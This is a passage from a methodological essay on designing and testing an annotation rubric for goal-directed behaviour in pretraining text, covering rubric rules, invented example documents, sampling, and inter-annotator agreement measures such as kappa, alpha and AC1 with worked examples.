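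In *SAGA* (2024), annotators decide whether a participant in a story is aiming at a goal, and then describe the goal in their own words. An annotator who can't describe the goal has a good reason to answer no. The descriptions also reveal cases where two annotators gave the same answer with different goals in mind.

Component questions also let a developer change the definition later without new labels. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022) propose building definitions from adjustable parts in *Hate Speech Criteria*. They list five criteria:

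- which groups can be targets
- whether dominant groups count
- whether it matters who is speaking
- how the text refers to the group
- what consequences it might have

Designers can set most of these broadly or narrowly, or deliberately leave them open. A social media platform might want a broad definition to keep its users safe, while a system that supports criminal prosecutions needs a narrow one. Only the reference to the group is required, because without it the text is just an ordinary insult.

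Khurana and colleagues checked the definitions behind 20 English datasets and found that none mentioned whether the speaker's identity mattered. People who reuse such a dataset can't know what its annotators assumed. A rubric for goal pursuit can state which agents count, whether the goal must be explicit, whether someone must carry out the action, and whether there must be an obstacle. Khurana and colleagues didn't test whether their criteria raise agreement.

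The layout of the questions is also part of the rubric. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) tested five versions of the screen on which annotators labelled tweets. The version affected the percentage of tweets marked as hateful or offensive and the performance of models trained on the labels. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) extended the test to seven language models and 12 task designs, which varied features such as the order of the questions and whether the model also had to give its confidence. Designers should therefore fix the layout before the main round of labelling and publish it with the rules.

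### How much text gets one label

Annotators could label whole documents, passages, sentences or tokens. They often agree more on smaller units. In *LongEval* (2023), annotators agreed more when they judged the parts of a summary separately than when they judged the whole summary. Results were mixed in *CQA-Eval* (2025), where experts assessed long answers to medical questions. When the experts judged smaller pieces, Randolph's kappa for correctness rose from 0.74 to about 0.9, but kappa for relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3.

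This is probably because a reader can often check whether a sentence is correct without the rest of the answer, but needs the rest to judge whether it is relevant. Goal pursuit is more like relevance. "She moved the ladder" could describe burglary, window cleaning or tidying up, and a reader needs the surrounding sentences to tell which. A single token is even less informative. Rathi and Radford's filter works on tokens, but it would make little sense to ask a person whether the word "ladder" shows goal pursuit.

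Whole documents have the opposite problem. Suppose 5% of passages in a collection contain a demonstration, spread at random. A page with one passage then has a 5% chance of containing a demonstration, but a page with 40 passages has an 87% chance. If annotators flag every document that contains a demonstration, the label will largely measure document length. They could flag only documents that are mainly about goal pursuit, but then they would have to estimate proportions, which people probably do inconsistently.

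A passage about a paragraph long is a reasonable compromise. It is usually long enough to include a goal and an action, and a developer can later decide what share of a document's passages must be positive before the filter removes the document. Johnson and colleagues used three-sentence passages, which are long enough for Elsa's trip to Bergen but would often separate a goal from the actions that serve it.

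Annotators labelling a passage also need to know something about the rest of the page. Johnson and colleagues showed them a short description of the source document, written by a language model with instructions to be "extremely surface-level" and not to interpret. The description told annotators what kind of page they were reading without suggesting an answer. Showing more of the page would settle more cases, such as those where the author states a goal two paragraphs earlier. But the classifier learns from the same labels, so if annotators see earlier paragraphs that it doesn't, some of its training examples will look mislabelled. The simplest policy is to give annotators and the classifier the same text.

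### When annotators can't tell

Annotators who can only answer yes or no will guess when they don't know, and nobody will be able to separate the guesses from the judgements. But if "can't tell" is always available, some annotators will use it to avoid difficult decisions.

Johnson and colleagues dealt with this by listing conditions. For one task, deciding which of two events happened first, their prompt for language models allows "too hard to tell" if the events are parts of the same episode with no logical order, if they involve unrelated people with no shared context, or if ordering them would take knowledge that the text doesn't support. The prompt also includes the line "uncertainty is not a failure", which is sensible advice for human annotators too.

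The rubric should give annotators a separate label for uncertainty instead of a point on the rating scale. In *SAGA*, annotators rate a participant's success in achieving a goal from 1 (fully successful) to 5 (unsuccessful), and use 3 when they are unsure. Averaging these ratings treats an unsure answer as a judgement that the participant was half successful.

### Who should write the rules

In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines*, Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues (2025) conclude that structured guidelines designed by people make annotation more consistent. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.853 for task-specific guidelines, 0.741 for pattern-based guidelines and 0.703 for guidelines generated by ChatGPT. This seems to be evidence against having a language model write the rubric.

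These guidelines were three sets of advice for people learning to use a chatbot, not instructions for annotators. The learners had to get ChatGPT to act as a teacher and explain the dangers of social media, and annotators then judged whether their prompts followed the advice. The task-specific set included listing the subtopics of interest, the pattern-based set included having the chatbot ask the questions, and the ChatGPT set included a suitable tone and clarity. The kappas therefore measure how easily annotators could recognise each kind of advice in a prompt, and it isn't surprising that they found a list of subtopics easier to recognise than clarity.

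The comparison also used only 12 prompts, with two annotators for each. If two annotators judge one feature on 12 prompts that divide about evenly between yes and no, a single disagreement lowers kappa from 1 to 0.83, and a second lowers it to 0.67. The published figures combine several features, so they are somewhat less sensitive to a single disagreement, but small differences between them still mean little.

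The result supports basing a rubric on features that annotators can point to rather than qualities they have to sense, whoever writes the rules. It doesn't show that a language model would write a worse rubric for goal pursuit. A model could reasonably write a first draft, as long as people then test it on real pages.

### A sample rubric

The rubric below fits on one screen. Following the choices above, it uses prescriptive rules, component questions, passages as the unit of annotation and a restricted "can't tell" option. No annotators have tested it.

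Read the passage and answer each question with "yes", "no" or "can't tell".

1. Goal: does the passage state an aim, or describe actions that would be an odd coincidence without one? If so, write the aim in a few words.
2. Action: does the passage describe at least one step towards that aim?
3. Agent: does a person, group, animal or program take that step in the passage?
4. Adjustment: does something get in the agent's way, and does the agent then do something different to reach the same aim?

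Include:

- fictional characters, and narrators who describe what they did
- companies, governments and programs
- attempts that fail or are still in progress
- actions with no named agent, if only a person, an organisation or a program acting for one could have performed them

Exclude:

- the author's purpose in writing, such as selling or persuading
- wishes and plans that nobody has acted on
- aims that are a figure of speech for something that responds in a fixed way, such as a plant or a thermostat
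- habits, unless the passage gives a purpose for them
- general claims about how people behave

If you are unsure:

- Judge what the passage depicts, even if you doubt that it is true or suspect another motive.
- If only a specialist would notice an aim or an obstacle, answer as an ordinary reader would.
- If two readings are equally natural, choose the one that assumes less.
- Answer "can't tell" only if the passage is garbled, stops too early or depends on a word with two meanings.

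The broad version of the label requires a yes to questions 1 and 2. The combination recommended earlier (an agent, a goal and an action) requires a yes to questions 1 to 3, and the narrow version requires a yes to all four. Since annotators answer every question for each document, a developer can calculate all three labels from one round of annotation.

Some of these rules are arbitrary, and a different project could reasonably change them. The tie-breaking rules favour "no" to limit how much text the filter deletes. A developer more worried about leaving demonstrations in the data would reverse them. To cover cases like the woman with the ladder, the rule about odd coincidences departs from Johnson and colleagues' practice of rating only the text as written.

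### Nine documents, two labels

The nine examples below are invented, and each is much shorter than a real web page. Their labels come from applying the rubric, not from a test with annotators.

| Document | Text | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | For a crisp crust, put a tray of water in the oven. If the top browns too fast, cover it with foil. | Yes | No |
| Marathon diary | I still want to finish in under four hours. My shin hurts when I run, so this week I swam instead. | Yes | Yes |
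| Annotated chess game | White puts a rook on d1 to control the open file. Black's knight lands on d5, and White pushes a pawn to c4. | Yes | No |
| Forum answer | I had the same crash. Reinstalling the driver did nothing, so I rolled back the last update, and now it starts. | Yes | Yes |
| Encyclopaedia life of a general | In 1642 he marched north to relieve the garrison at Harwick. He became governor in 1645 and died in 1651. | Yes | No |
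| Advertisement | Glimmo leaves windows gleaming. £3.99 at all good hardware shops. | No | No |
| Botany page | Young shoots seek the light, and bend towards it as the cells on their shaded side grow longer. | No | No |
| Post stating a wish | I'd love to learn the cello one day. | No | No |
| Essay on planning | A good plan leaves room for things to go wrong. | No | No |

Three documents change from yes to no under the narrow version. The recipe has an aim (a crisp crust), steps towards it and a response to an obstacle, but it doesn't describe anyone baking. Of the three, only the recipe would also get a no under the recommended combination. If the page opened with the baker's story of how she burned three loaves before she thought of using foil, that passage would get a yes under every version.

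The general has an aim and acts on it, but he meets no obstacle. A full-length biography would probably include one, such as a flooded river he had to go around. If annotators labelled whole documents, the narrow label could therefore change to yes under the same definition.

The chess game is the most debatable. A chess player will see that the knight blocks the file and that the pawn attacks the knight, so White has met an obstacle and responded to it. The text doesn't explain any of this, and an ordinary reader would see three moves in a row. Under the rubric, the answer to the adjustment question is therefore no. If the text included the comment "White pushes a pawn to drive the knight away", the answer would be yes. Language models may label the game using detailed chess knowledge, despite the rule about specialists, unless the prompt includes an example like this one.

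The diary and the forum answer are still labelled "yes" because each describes something that went wrong and what the writer did next. The forum answer never states an aim, but people rarely reinstall a driver and then roll back an update unless they want to fix something.

The last four documents get a no under both versions, though some only narrowly. Nobody in the Glimmo advertisement is trying to clean a window, and the company's aim of selling window spray doesn't count because the rubric excludes the author's purpose. If the advertisement said "for gleaming windows, spray on Glimmo and wipe", it would be a yes under the broad version for the same reason as the recipe. The botany page gets a no only because the rubric excludes figures of speech. Otherwise, "seek the light" would count as an aim and bending as an action, and the page would be a yes under the broad version. The cello post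 has an aim but no action, and the essay describes nobody pursuing a goal. But essays on planning often include anecdotes, and a passage about how the author's sister rescued her wedding after the caterer cancelled would be a yes under both versions.

The broad version flags five of the nine documents and the narrow version flags two. The examples were chosen to test the rules, so these counts don't measure how common either label is on the web. But they show that a developer could more than halve the amount of flagged text by changing the definition, without any annotator changing an answer.

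### Settling the disagreements that remain

Annotators will still disagree about some documents. Projects usually settle these cases by adjudication, in which a further annotator decides or the annotators discuss the case until they agree. Röttger and colleagues describe one abuse dataset where an expert resolved the disagreements and another where experts led a group discussion.

An adjudicator can help later annotators by asking, before picking a label, whether a rule could settle similar documents. Picking the label alone leaves the next annotator with the same problem. In one of Levi and colleagues' examples, a sentence mentions Trump "on the DNC hack" during a presidential debate, and the annotators disagreed about whether the hack counts as a complication when the sentence only refers to it. Levi and colleagues suggest that a formal rule about such references could resolve this. In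 another example, a sentence says that a rebranding in 1984 included targeting the luxury market. One annotator thought that this resolved a situation, and the other saw no plot in it. A general rule is unlikely to help here, because they had understood the word "rebranding" differently.

When a rule would help, the adjudicator should write it, add the document to the rubric as an example and correct any earlier labels it affects. For example, a rule about moves in chess commentaries would settle many web pages. If no rule would help, the document is truly borderline. The adjudicator can still choose a label if the project needs one, but should keep the original answers and mark the document as disputed so that the developer can later check how much the filter depends on these documents.

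Each new rule also adds to the training and the time per document that annotators need to apply the rubric correctly. The designers can stop adding rules when the remaining disagreements have nothing in common.

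## Drawing a test sample and calculating agreement

Once a rubric has stopped changing, its designers need to test whether other people apply it in the same way. The test needs documents that they didn't discuss while writing the rules, because annotators who have already argued about how to label chess commentaries, for example, will agree on them even if the rubric is unclear.

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, summarise the strictest standard for testing agreement, which comes from the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff. It requires at least three annotators, chosen by criteria that another team could follow, who work independently from instructions fixed in advance. Adding rules during labelling or letting annotators discuss hard cases before they answer breaks this standard. A developer can still train a classifier on labels reached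 through discussion, but can't use them to measure how far the annotators agreed.

Long-term collaborators are also a problem, because knowing the project's aims may lead them to agree. Artstein and Poesio accept expert annotators where the judgement needs them, but the result then applies only to annotators from the same pool. The people who wrote the goal-pursuit rubric know the most about the project, so their agreement with each other is the least informative.

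### Finding enough true cases

The simplest design is a random sample, in which every document has the same chance of selection. If 5% of documents contain a goal-directed demonstration, 1,000 random documents will include about 50 true cases, give or take 13. If an annotator catches 80% of true cases, an estimate of that rate from only 50 cases has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Finding 200 true cases would require labelling about 4,000 documents, and the correct label for nearly all of them would be "no".

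Artstein and Poesio also cite Krippendorff's rule that a sample should be large enough for each category to produce at least five agreements by chance. Two annotators who each flag 9% of documents would both flag about 0.8% of them by chance, so they need roughly 620 documents. If they each flag 2%, they need 12,500. A random pilot of a few hundred documents is a sensible start, because the broad version of the label may be common enough for a random sample to suffice.

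If the label is rare, the designers can enrich the sample by drawing more documents from where true cases are likely to be. A score from a word list or a small classifier takes little compute and is enough to find these documents. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 50,000 true cases, and the designers split it into the highest-scoring tenth and the rest.

| | Highest-scoring tenth | The rest |
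|---|---|---|
| Documents in the collection | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| True cases among them | 32,000 | 18,000 |
| Documents labelled | 500 | 500 |
| True cases among those labelled | 160 | 10 |
| Documents that each labelled one stands for | 200 | 1,800 |

The annotators see about 170 true cases instead of 50. But true cases make up 17% of this sample and only 5% of the collection, so the designers weight each labelled document by the number of documents it stands for. The estimated number of true cases is then 160 × 200 + 10 × 1,800 = 50,000, which is 5% of the collection, as it should be. To calculate agreement in the same way, the designers add up the weights of the documents that both annotators flagged, that only one flagged and that neither flagged, and use those totals in the formulas below.

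Reweighting makes the estimates depend heavily on a few documents. The ten true cases from the low-scoring group carry 36% of the prevalence estimate, and if the draw had included only five, the estimate would have been 4.1%. The 170 true cases give only about as much precision as 64 random ones for estimating how many of the collection's true cases an annotator catches. The enriched sample is therefore much better than a random sample for studying what annotators disagree about, but only slightly better for describing the collection. A more accurate score or more labelled documents from the low-scoring group would improve it.

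Every document also needs some chance of being selected. For example, weighting can't correct for DesireDB's selection by keyword, because its annotators never saw passages without the keywords. The designers should shuffle the two groups together and hide the scores from the annotators, who may lean towards "yes" if they know that a document scored highly.

### The formulas and a worked example

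Suppose two annotators label the same 1,000 documents. Each catches 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that they err independently. Real annotators make many of the same mistakes, which raises their agreement without improving their labels.

The annotators agree in flagging 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the true cases and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the rest. At 50% prevalence, they both flag 500 × 0.64 + 500 × 0.0025 = 321 documents. At 5% prevalence, they both flag 50 × 0.64 + 950 × 0.0025 = 34. The other counts are calculated the same way, and all counts are rounded to whole documents.

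| | 50% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer yes (a) | 321 | 34 |
| Only the first answers yes (b) | 104 | 53 |
| Only the second answers yes (c) | 104 | 53 |
| Both answer no (d) | 471 | 859 |

**Raw agreement** is the share of documents that get the same label from both annotators:

raw agreement = (a + d) ÷ (a + b + c + d)

This gives an agreement of 0.79 at 50% prevalence and 0.89 at 5%. With three or more annotators, agreement is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same answer. If two annotators answer yes and one answers no, one of the three pairs agrees, so the document scores 0.33.

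**Cohen's kappa** subtracts the agreement that two annotators would reach if each kept their own rate of yes answers but scattered them at random:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If one annotator flags a share p₁ of the documents and the other flags a share p₂, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). At 50% prevalence, each annotator flags 42.5% of the documents, so chance agreement is 0.425² + 0.575² = 0.511 and kappa is (0.793 − 0.511) ÷ 0.489 = 0.58. At 5% prevalence, each flags 8.75%, so chance agreement is 0.840 and kappa is 0.33.

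**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

Expected disagreement is the share of documents on which the annotators would disagree if all their answers were pooled and dealt out again at random. For yes/no labels with N answers, of which Y are yes, it is 2Y(N − Y) ÷ [N(N − 1)]. At 5% prevalence, the two annotators give 2,000 answers, including 175 yeses, so expected disagreement is 0.1598. They disagree on 0.1063 of the documents, so alpha is 1 − 0.1063 ÷ 0.1598 = 0.33. At 50% prevalence, alpha is 0.58.

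Alpha and kappa match here because both annotators flag the same number of documents. Suppose one annotator flags 10 documents out of 100, and a more lenient one flags the same 10 and 20 others. Kappa is then 0.41 and alpha is 0.38, because kappa counts part of the difference in leniency as expected. Artstein and Poesio recommend coefficients like alpha for testing a rubric, since other annotators will usually label the rest of the collection and any difference in leniency will affect their labels too. They add that the choice rarely matters much in practice, and matters less as the number of annotators grows. Fleiss' kappa pools the annotators' answers, as alpha does, so a paper that reports "kappa" should specify which one it means.

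Alpha can also handle any number of annotators, missing labels and several kinds of scale, as Krippendorff (2021) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*. It therefore suits a project in which each annotator labels only some of the documents. If the rubric allows "can't tell", the designers could enter those answers as missing, but this removes the hardest documents from the calculation and makes agreement look better than it was. It is safer to calculate alpha twice, once with "can't tell" as missing and once with it as a third category.

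On an ordered scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 is worse than one between 4 and 5. Alpha allows for this by multiplying each disagreement, observed and expected, by a distance. The simplest distance is the squared difference between the two ratings, which assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. The ordinal version makes no such assumption. It measures how many ratings lie between two points:

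distance = (ratings from one point to the other, inclusive − half the ratings at the two end points)²

Suppose annotators rate goal pursuit as absent (1) 140 times, faint (2) 40 times and clear (3) 20 times. The distance between 1 and 2 is (180 − 90)² = 8,100, the distance between 2 and 3 is (60 − 30)² = 900, and the distance between 1 and 3 is (200 − 80)² = 14,400. Confusing "absent" with "clear" therefore counts 16 times as much as confusing "faint" with "clear".

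**Gwet's AC1** has the same form as kappa but a different idea of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that annotators guess only some of the time, and that a guess is equally likely to be yes or no. If at least one annotator guesses, they agree half the time. He estimates how often that happens from how evenly the answers are split, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of yes answers. Chance agreement is half of this:

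AC1 = (raw agreement − 2p(1 − p)) ÷ (1 − 2p(1 − p))

At 50% prevalence, chance agreement is 2 × 0.425 × 0.575 = 0.489 and AC1 is 0.59. At 5%, chance agreement is 0.160 and AC1 is 0.87.

**Positive agreement** ignores the documents that neither annotator flagged:

positive agreement = 2a ÷ (2a + b + c)

When both annotators flag the same number of documents, this value is the chance that a document flagged by one was also flagged by the other. It is 0.76 at 50% prevalence and 0.39 at 5%. The same calculation for the "no" labels, with d in place of a, gives 0.82 at 50% prevalence and 0.94 at 5%.

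### Why the measures part company

The middle column below gives the results the same two annotators would get on the enriched sample without reweighting, assuming their error rates are the same in both groups.

| Measure | 50% prevalence | 17% (enriched, unweighted) | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
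| Gwet's AC1 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Positive agreement | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The annotators agree on 68% of true cases of goal-directed behaviour and 90.5% of other documents, which they find easier to label. Raw agreement therefore rises as the share of true cases in the sample falls.

Kappa falls because of the false alarms. At 50% prevalence, each annotator flags 425 documents, of which 400 are true cases. At 5%, each flags about 88, of which 40 are true cases and the other 48 are mistakes. The annotators' error rates are the same in both collections, but the second has far more documents without a demonstration that they can wrongly flag, and they mostly make their mistakes on different ones. Each annotator's flags are correct 94% of the time in the first collection and 46% of the time in the second, which will also limit any classifier trained or scored on their labels.

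Kappa falls at low prevalence even when raw agreement stays the same. Gwet shows that raw agreement doesn't depend on prevalence if annotators are equally accurate on both kinds of document. Two annotators who are each right 90% of the time on both kinds agree on 82% of documents in any collection, but their kappa is 0.64 at 50% prevalence and 0.25 at 5%.

Researchers have called this pattern a paradox since Feinstein and Cicchetti's *High agreement but low Kappa* (1990), and have responded to it in two main ways. Gwet thinks kappa is flawed because it estimates chance agreement poorly when nearly all the answers are the same. Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and when one category is rare, that depends on whether annotators agree about the rare one. They also show that kappa is close to positive agreement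 for a rare label. In the example, kappa equals the positive agreement of 0.39 minus a correction of 0.06.

I find Artstein and Poesio more convincing for a label like goal pursuit. Two annotators who each flagged 5% of documents at random, without reading them, would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of documents, more than the careful annotators do at 5% prevalence. Their AC1 would also be higher, at 0.90. Their kappa would be 0 and their positive agreement 0.05, both lower than the careful pair's, as they should be.

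This mistake comes from AC1's assumption about guessing. For two annotators with the same rate of yes answers, kappa's chance agreement and AC1's chance agreement always add up to 1. When about half the answers are yes, both are near 0.5 and the coefficients nearly match. As yes answers become rare, kappa's chance agreement approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0, so AC1 is close to raw agreement. Gwet's assumption may suit a doctor who guesses at random between two diagnoses, but annotators looking for something rare probably answer "no" when they aren't sure, and the sample rubric above encourages them to.

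Gwet's example of kappa's failings has the same problem. Two raters judge whether each of 125 people has a trait. They agree that 118 people have it and disagree about the other seven. Scott's pi, a coefficient almost identical to alpha, is −0.03, while AC1 is 0.94. Gwet takes the raters' reliability as obvious, but they never agreed that anyone lacked the trait. If a project needed to find people without it, the negative value would be the more useful warning.

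Positive agreement doesn't correct for chance, so two annotators who each flag 90% of documents at random would score 0.90. The measure works best for rare labels and when reported alongside negative agreement.

Kappas from two studies are comparable only if the label was about equally common in both. The same annotators get 0.54 on the enriched sample and 0.33 on the collection it came from. In practice the gap could be smaller or larger, because high-scoring documents without a demonstration tend to resemble those with one, so annotators will probably flag more of them by mistake.

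### Two recent cases

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the reasoning of AI agents working on scientific tasks. The labels covered steps, such as forming a hypothesis or gathering evidence, and the links between them. Three experts then checked the labels in 25 of the 626 records. They agreed with each other in 92.6% of 2,492 pairwise comparisons, with a kappa of 0.067.

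Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low kappa to how rarely the experts rejected a label, and prefer PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa), which was 0.853. For two categories, PABAK is the same as Randolph's kappa, which is calculated from raw agreement alone, so it adds no information to the 92.6%. They describe agreement as "substantial" in the main text on the basis of these two figures and report kappa only in an appendix.

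Four of the six comparisons between pairs of experts had a kappa slightly below zero. In one of them, the percentages imply that one expert rejected about 39 of the model's step labels, the other rejected about four, and they disagreed on about 43. Since 43 is the sum of their rejections, they can't have rejected any of the same labels. The experts did find most of the labels acceptable, as the raw figure suggests, but the check provides almost no evidence that they could recognise the same bad labels, which is what kappa measures here. The lack of overlap also explains why the experts agreed more often with the model (95.7%) than with each other. If two experts each reject a few different labels, they disagree with each other on all of those labels, but each disagrees with the model only on the ones they rejected themselves.

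*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent example of reporting agreement question by question. A language model filled in 30 fields of information about each of 102 datasets, using the papers that describe them. Twenty-two annotators then rated the entries as correct, partially correct or not correct, with at least three ratings per entry. Overall agreement was high, and ratings were unanimous for 61.5% of entries, but agreement on individual fields, measured by AC1, ranged from 0.96 to −0.09.

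| Field | AC1 |
|---|---|
| Whether the dataset is still being updated | 0.96 |
| How missing values were filled in | 0.93 |
| How the data were cleaned and formatted | 0.46 |
| How the quality of the annotations was analysed | 0.45 |
| Publisher | −0.09 |

Annotators couldn't agree whether the publisher was the website hosting the dataset, the conference where the paper appeared or the institution its authors worked for, even though the publisher field might look like the easiest of these. Arda and colleagues reasonably blame the definition rather than the annotators. An average over all 30 fields would have hidden the problem, and a single agreement figure for goal pursuit could hide a similar problem in the question about agents.

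The second row needs more caution because only 4% of the papers explain how missing values were filled in, so the annotators were nearly always recording that no explanation was given. A rubric question that is almost always answered "no" can get a similarly high AC1 even if annotators never agree on a "yes". Arda and colleagues report AC1 as well as alpha because alpha can look low when most answers are the same. Reporting both is a good policy, particularly if the counts are included to explain the difference.

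### How certain the figures are

An agreement figure from a sample has a margin of error. Testing whether it is better than chance isn't much use, since even poor annotators usually pass. A confidence interval is more informative, and the easiest way to get one is the bootstrap, which resamples the documents:

1. Draw documents at random from the labelled sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some documents will appear twice or more and others not at all.
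2. Keep all the labels and the weight that belong to each document.
3. Calculate kappa, or any other measure, on the new sample.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

For an enriched sample, the bootstrap should draw separately from the high-scoring and low-scoring groups. If annotators labelled several passages from each page, it should draw whole pages. Passages from the same page, such as a memoir, tend to be alike, and treating them as unrelated would make the interval too narrow. The R package *krippendorffsalpha* calculates alpha with bootstrap intervals and accepts missing labels and ordered scales.

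In the worked example, the interval for kappa runs from about 0.52 to 0.63 at 50% prevalence and from about 0.24 to 0.43 at 5%. Both samples contain 1,000 documents, but the second interval is wider because it depends largely on the 34 documents that both annotators flagged. With 200 documents at 5% prevalence, it would run from about 0.1 to 0.55. Reweighting the enriched sample doesn't narrow the interval much. It still extends about 0.1 either side of 0.33, because most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring documents, each of which represents 1,800 others.

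These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from sampling documents. Another pair of annotators could produce an agreement figure well outside them, which is a good reason to use more than two annotators and to publish the results for each pair.

### Where the cut-offs come from

Two sets of cut-offs for kappa and alpha are in common use. The first comes from Krippendorff's 1980 book on content analysis. Researchers in computational linguistics have taken it to mean that values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio point out that Krippendorff's account of the lower boundary was "highly tentative and cautious". By 2004 he was calling even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

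The second set, by Landis and Koch (1977), is best known in medicine. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bands, called slight, fair, moderate, substantial and almost perfect. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* compares these bands with a later version in which "slight" becomes "poor" and "substantial" becomes "good". In Arda and colleagues' chart, "fair" starts at 0.4, where Landis and Koch's "moderate" starts, so a value of 0.45 has a different name in each.

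Neither set can show whether a rubric for goal pursuit is good enough. With the same error rates throughout, agreement between the two annotators in the worked example is "moderate" by kappa at 50% prevalence, "fair" by kappa at 5%, and "almost perfect" by AC1 at 5%. The choice of distances on an ordered scale, and similar adjustments, can affect the result even more. In a study of what pronouns and similar expressions refer to, Artstein and Poesio obtained alphas from 0.122 to 0.998 for the same experiment by changing how they measured disagreement.

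The right standard also depends on what the labels are for. Artstein and Poesio found in their own work that only values above 0.8 ensured reasonable annotation quality, but they acknowledge that others have built useful collections at 0.7. They oppose making any threshold a condition of publication. A developer choosing a filter would learn more from positive agreement and the counts behind it, because these give some idea of how many deletions a second annotator would have disputed.

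### What to report

Artstein and Poesio ask researchers to describe how they collected the labels and to publish the full table of answers, so that readers can see whether a good overall figure hides disagreement about a rare category. For goal pursuit, a complete report would contain:

- how the documents were drawn and, for an enriched sample, the size of each group, the number labelled and the weights
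- the unit of annotation and how much of the surrounding page annotators saw
- the number of annotators, who they were and what training they had
- the version of the rubric, and confirmation that the annotators worked alone and that the figures predate any discussion
- the four counts (both yes, only the first, only the second, both no) for each pair of annotators
- raw agreement, positive agreement, the same figure for the noes, and alpha or a named version of kappa
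- the same measures for each question in the rubric as well as for the final label
- the number of "can't tell" answers and how the calculation treated them
- unweighted figures for the sample and reweighted figures for the collection, with the estimated prevalence in each
- confidence intervals, and whether they come from resampling passages or whole documents

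## How far people agree about agency and goals in text

There seems to be no published figure for how often people agree that a passage shows someone acting towards a goal. In the closest studies, annotators judged a character's thoughts, motives or wishes, or what an AI agent was doing. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.87, which is too wide for a developer to rely on any one of these figures as a forecast.

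### Thoughts and goals in pretraining text

Only one of these studies, by Johnson and colleagues, drew its passages from text collected for training language models. They used Dolma, an open collection of web pages, news, encyclopaedia articles, books and Reddit posts. They extracted about 51 million three-sentence passages from it and used a classifier to score how much each one resembled a story. They chose 400 passages to label by hand, taking 85% from those that scored above 0.5 and the rest regardless of score.

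Five of their rating scales concern agency, and each runs from 1 (not central to the passage) to 5 (extremely central). Calibrating the full scheme took several months. One author labelled all 400 passages, and a second author and another annotator shared the work of labelling 122 of them again for agency. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each scale.

| What annotators rated | People | Three language models | Trained classifier |
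|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (events seen through a character's eyes) | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| A character's thoughts and goals | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Conflict | 0.77 | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.72 |
| A character's emotions | 0.71 | 0.69 to 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Change in a character's state | 0.69 | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.62 |

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and Gemma 4 31B. Each rated 200 of the passages, and the table compares its ratings with the first author's. The classifier, NarraBERT, is a small model trained on Gemma's labels for 25,000 other passages and tested on the remaining 200 hand-labelled ones. On thoughts and goals, the two sets of human ratings differed by 0.62 of a point on average. The models' ratings differed from the first author's by 0.55 to 0.65, and NarraBERT's by 0.62.

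The models therefore came about as close to the first author's ratings as the author's colleagues did. This is encouraging, but the comparison depends on one person's reading of the scales, and the three columns cover different passages. According to the paper's main text, NarraBERT was trained on Gemma's labels, but according to an appendix, it was trained on the hand-labelled passages and then retrained on all of them. If the appendix is right, the 0.72 doesn't come from an independent test.

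Of the five scales, conflict is the closest to an obstacle, because it includes a character's struggle with an institution, a machine or the physical world. Annotators agreed about conflict almost as well as about thoughts and goals. They agreed least about changes of state, perhaps because they could infer a change from an event such as a company's bankruptcy.

Johnson and colleagues also asked whether one event in a passage caused or enabled the next, and Cohen's kappa was 0.61 on 82 pairs of events. This is the closest they came to the link between an action and its purpose, but an action can cause or enable something that wasn't its purpose. In their example, a job applicant walks into the interview room and notices how large the panel is. Walking in enabled her to notice this, but she didn't walk in for that reason.

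Annotators labelling goal pursuit in a random sample of web pages would probably get an alpha below 0.78, because few passages would get high ratings. Most of the 400 passages were chosen because they looked like stories, so many had a character to rate. NarraBERT later scored 13 million passages, a quarter of which the team drew without regard to the story score, and its ratings on all five agency scales cluster near 1.

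The team also left out Dolma's sources of computer code, formal mathematics, scientific papers, instruction templates and question-and-answer pages with code. Many of the documents that are hardest to label for goal pursuit come from such sources, including forum answers about crashing software and laboratory methods with no named agent. Tutorials on ordinary web pages stayed in, but they scored low on most of the narrative features. Annotators could agree that a recipe contains little of anyone's thinking and still disagree about whether it shows goal pursuit.

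The main weakness of the comparison is that the scale for thoughts and goals rates mental life and doesn't require any action. In the prompt for the language models, the example of a 3 is a woman who rereads an unclear email, thinks she understands it and drafts a reply. The silent burglar and a program's log of its commands would both score about 1, so two annotators could give identical ratings throughout and still disagree about whether the burglar or the log showed goal pursuit.

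On the other hand, a yes/no question can be easier to agree on than a five-point scale, because annotators who would give a 4 and a 5 both answer yes. Johnson and colleagues don't report agreement on a yes/no version, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Goals, attempts and outcomes in known stories

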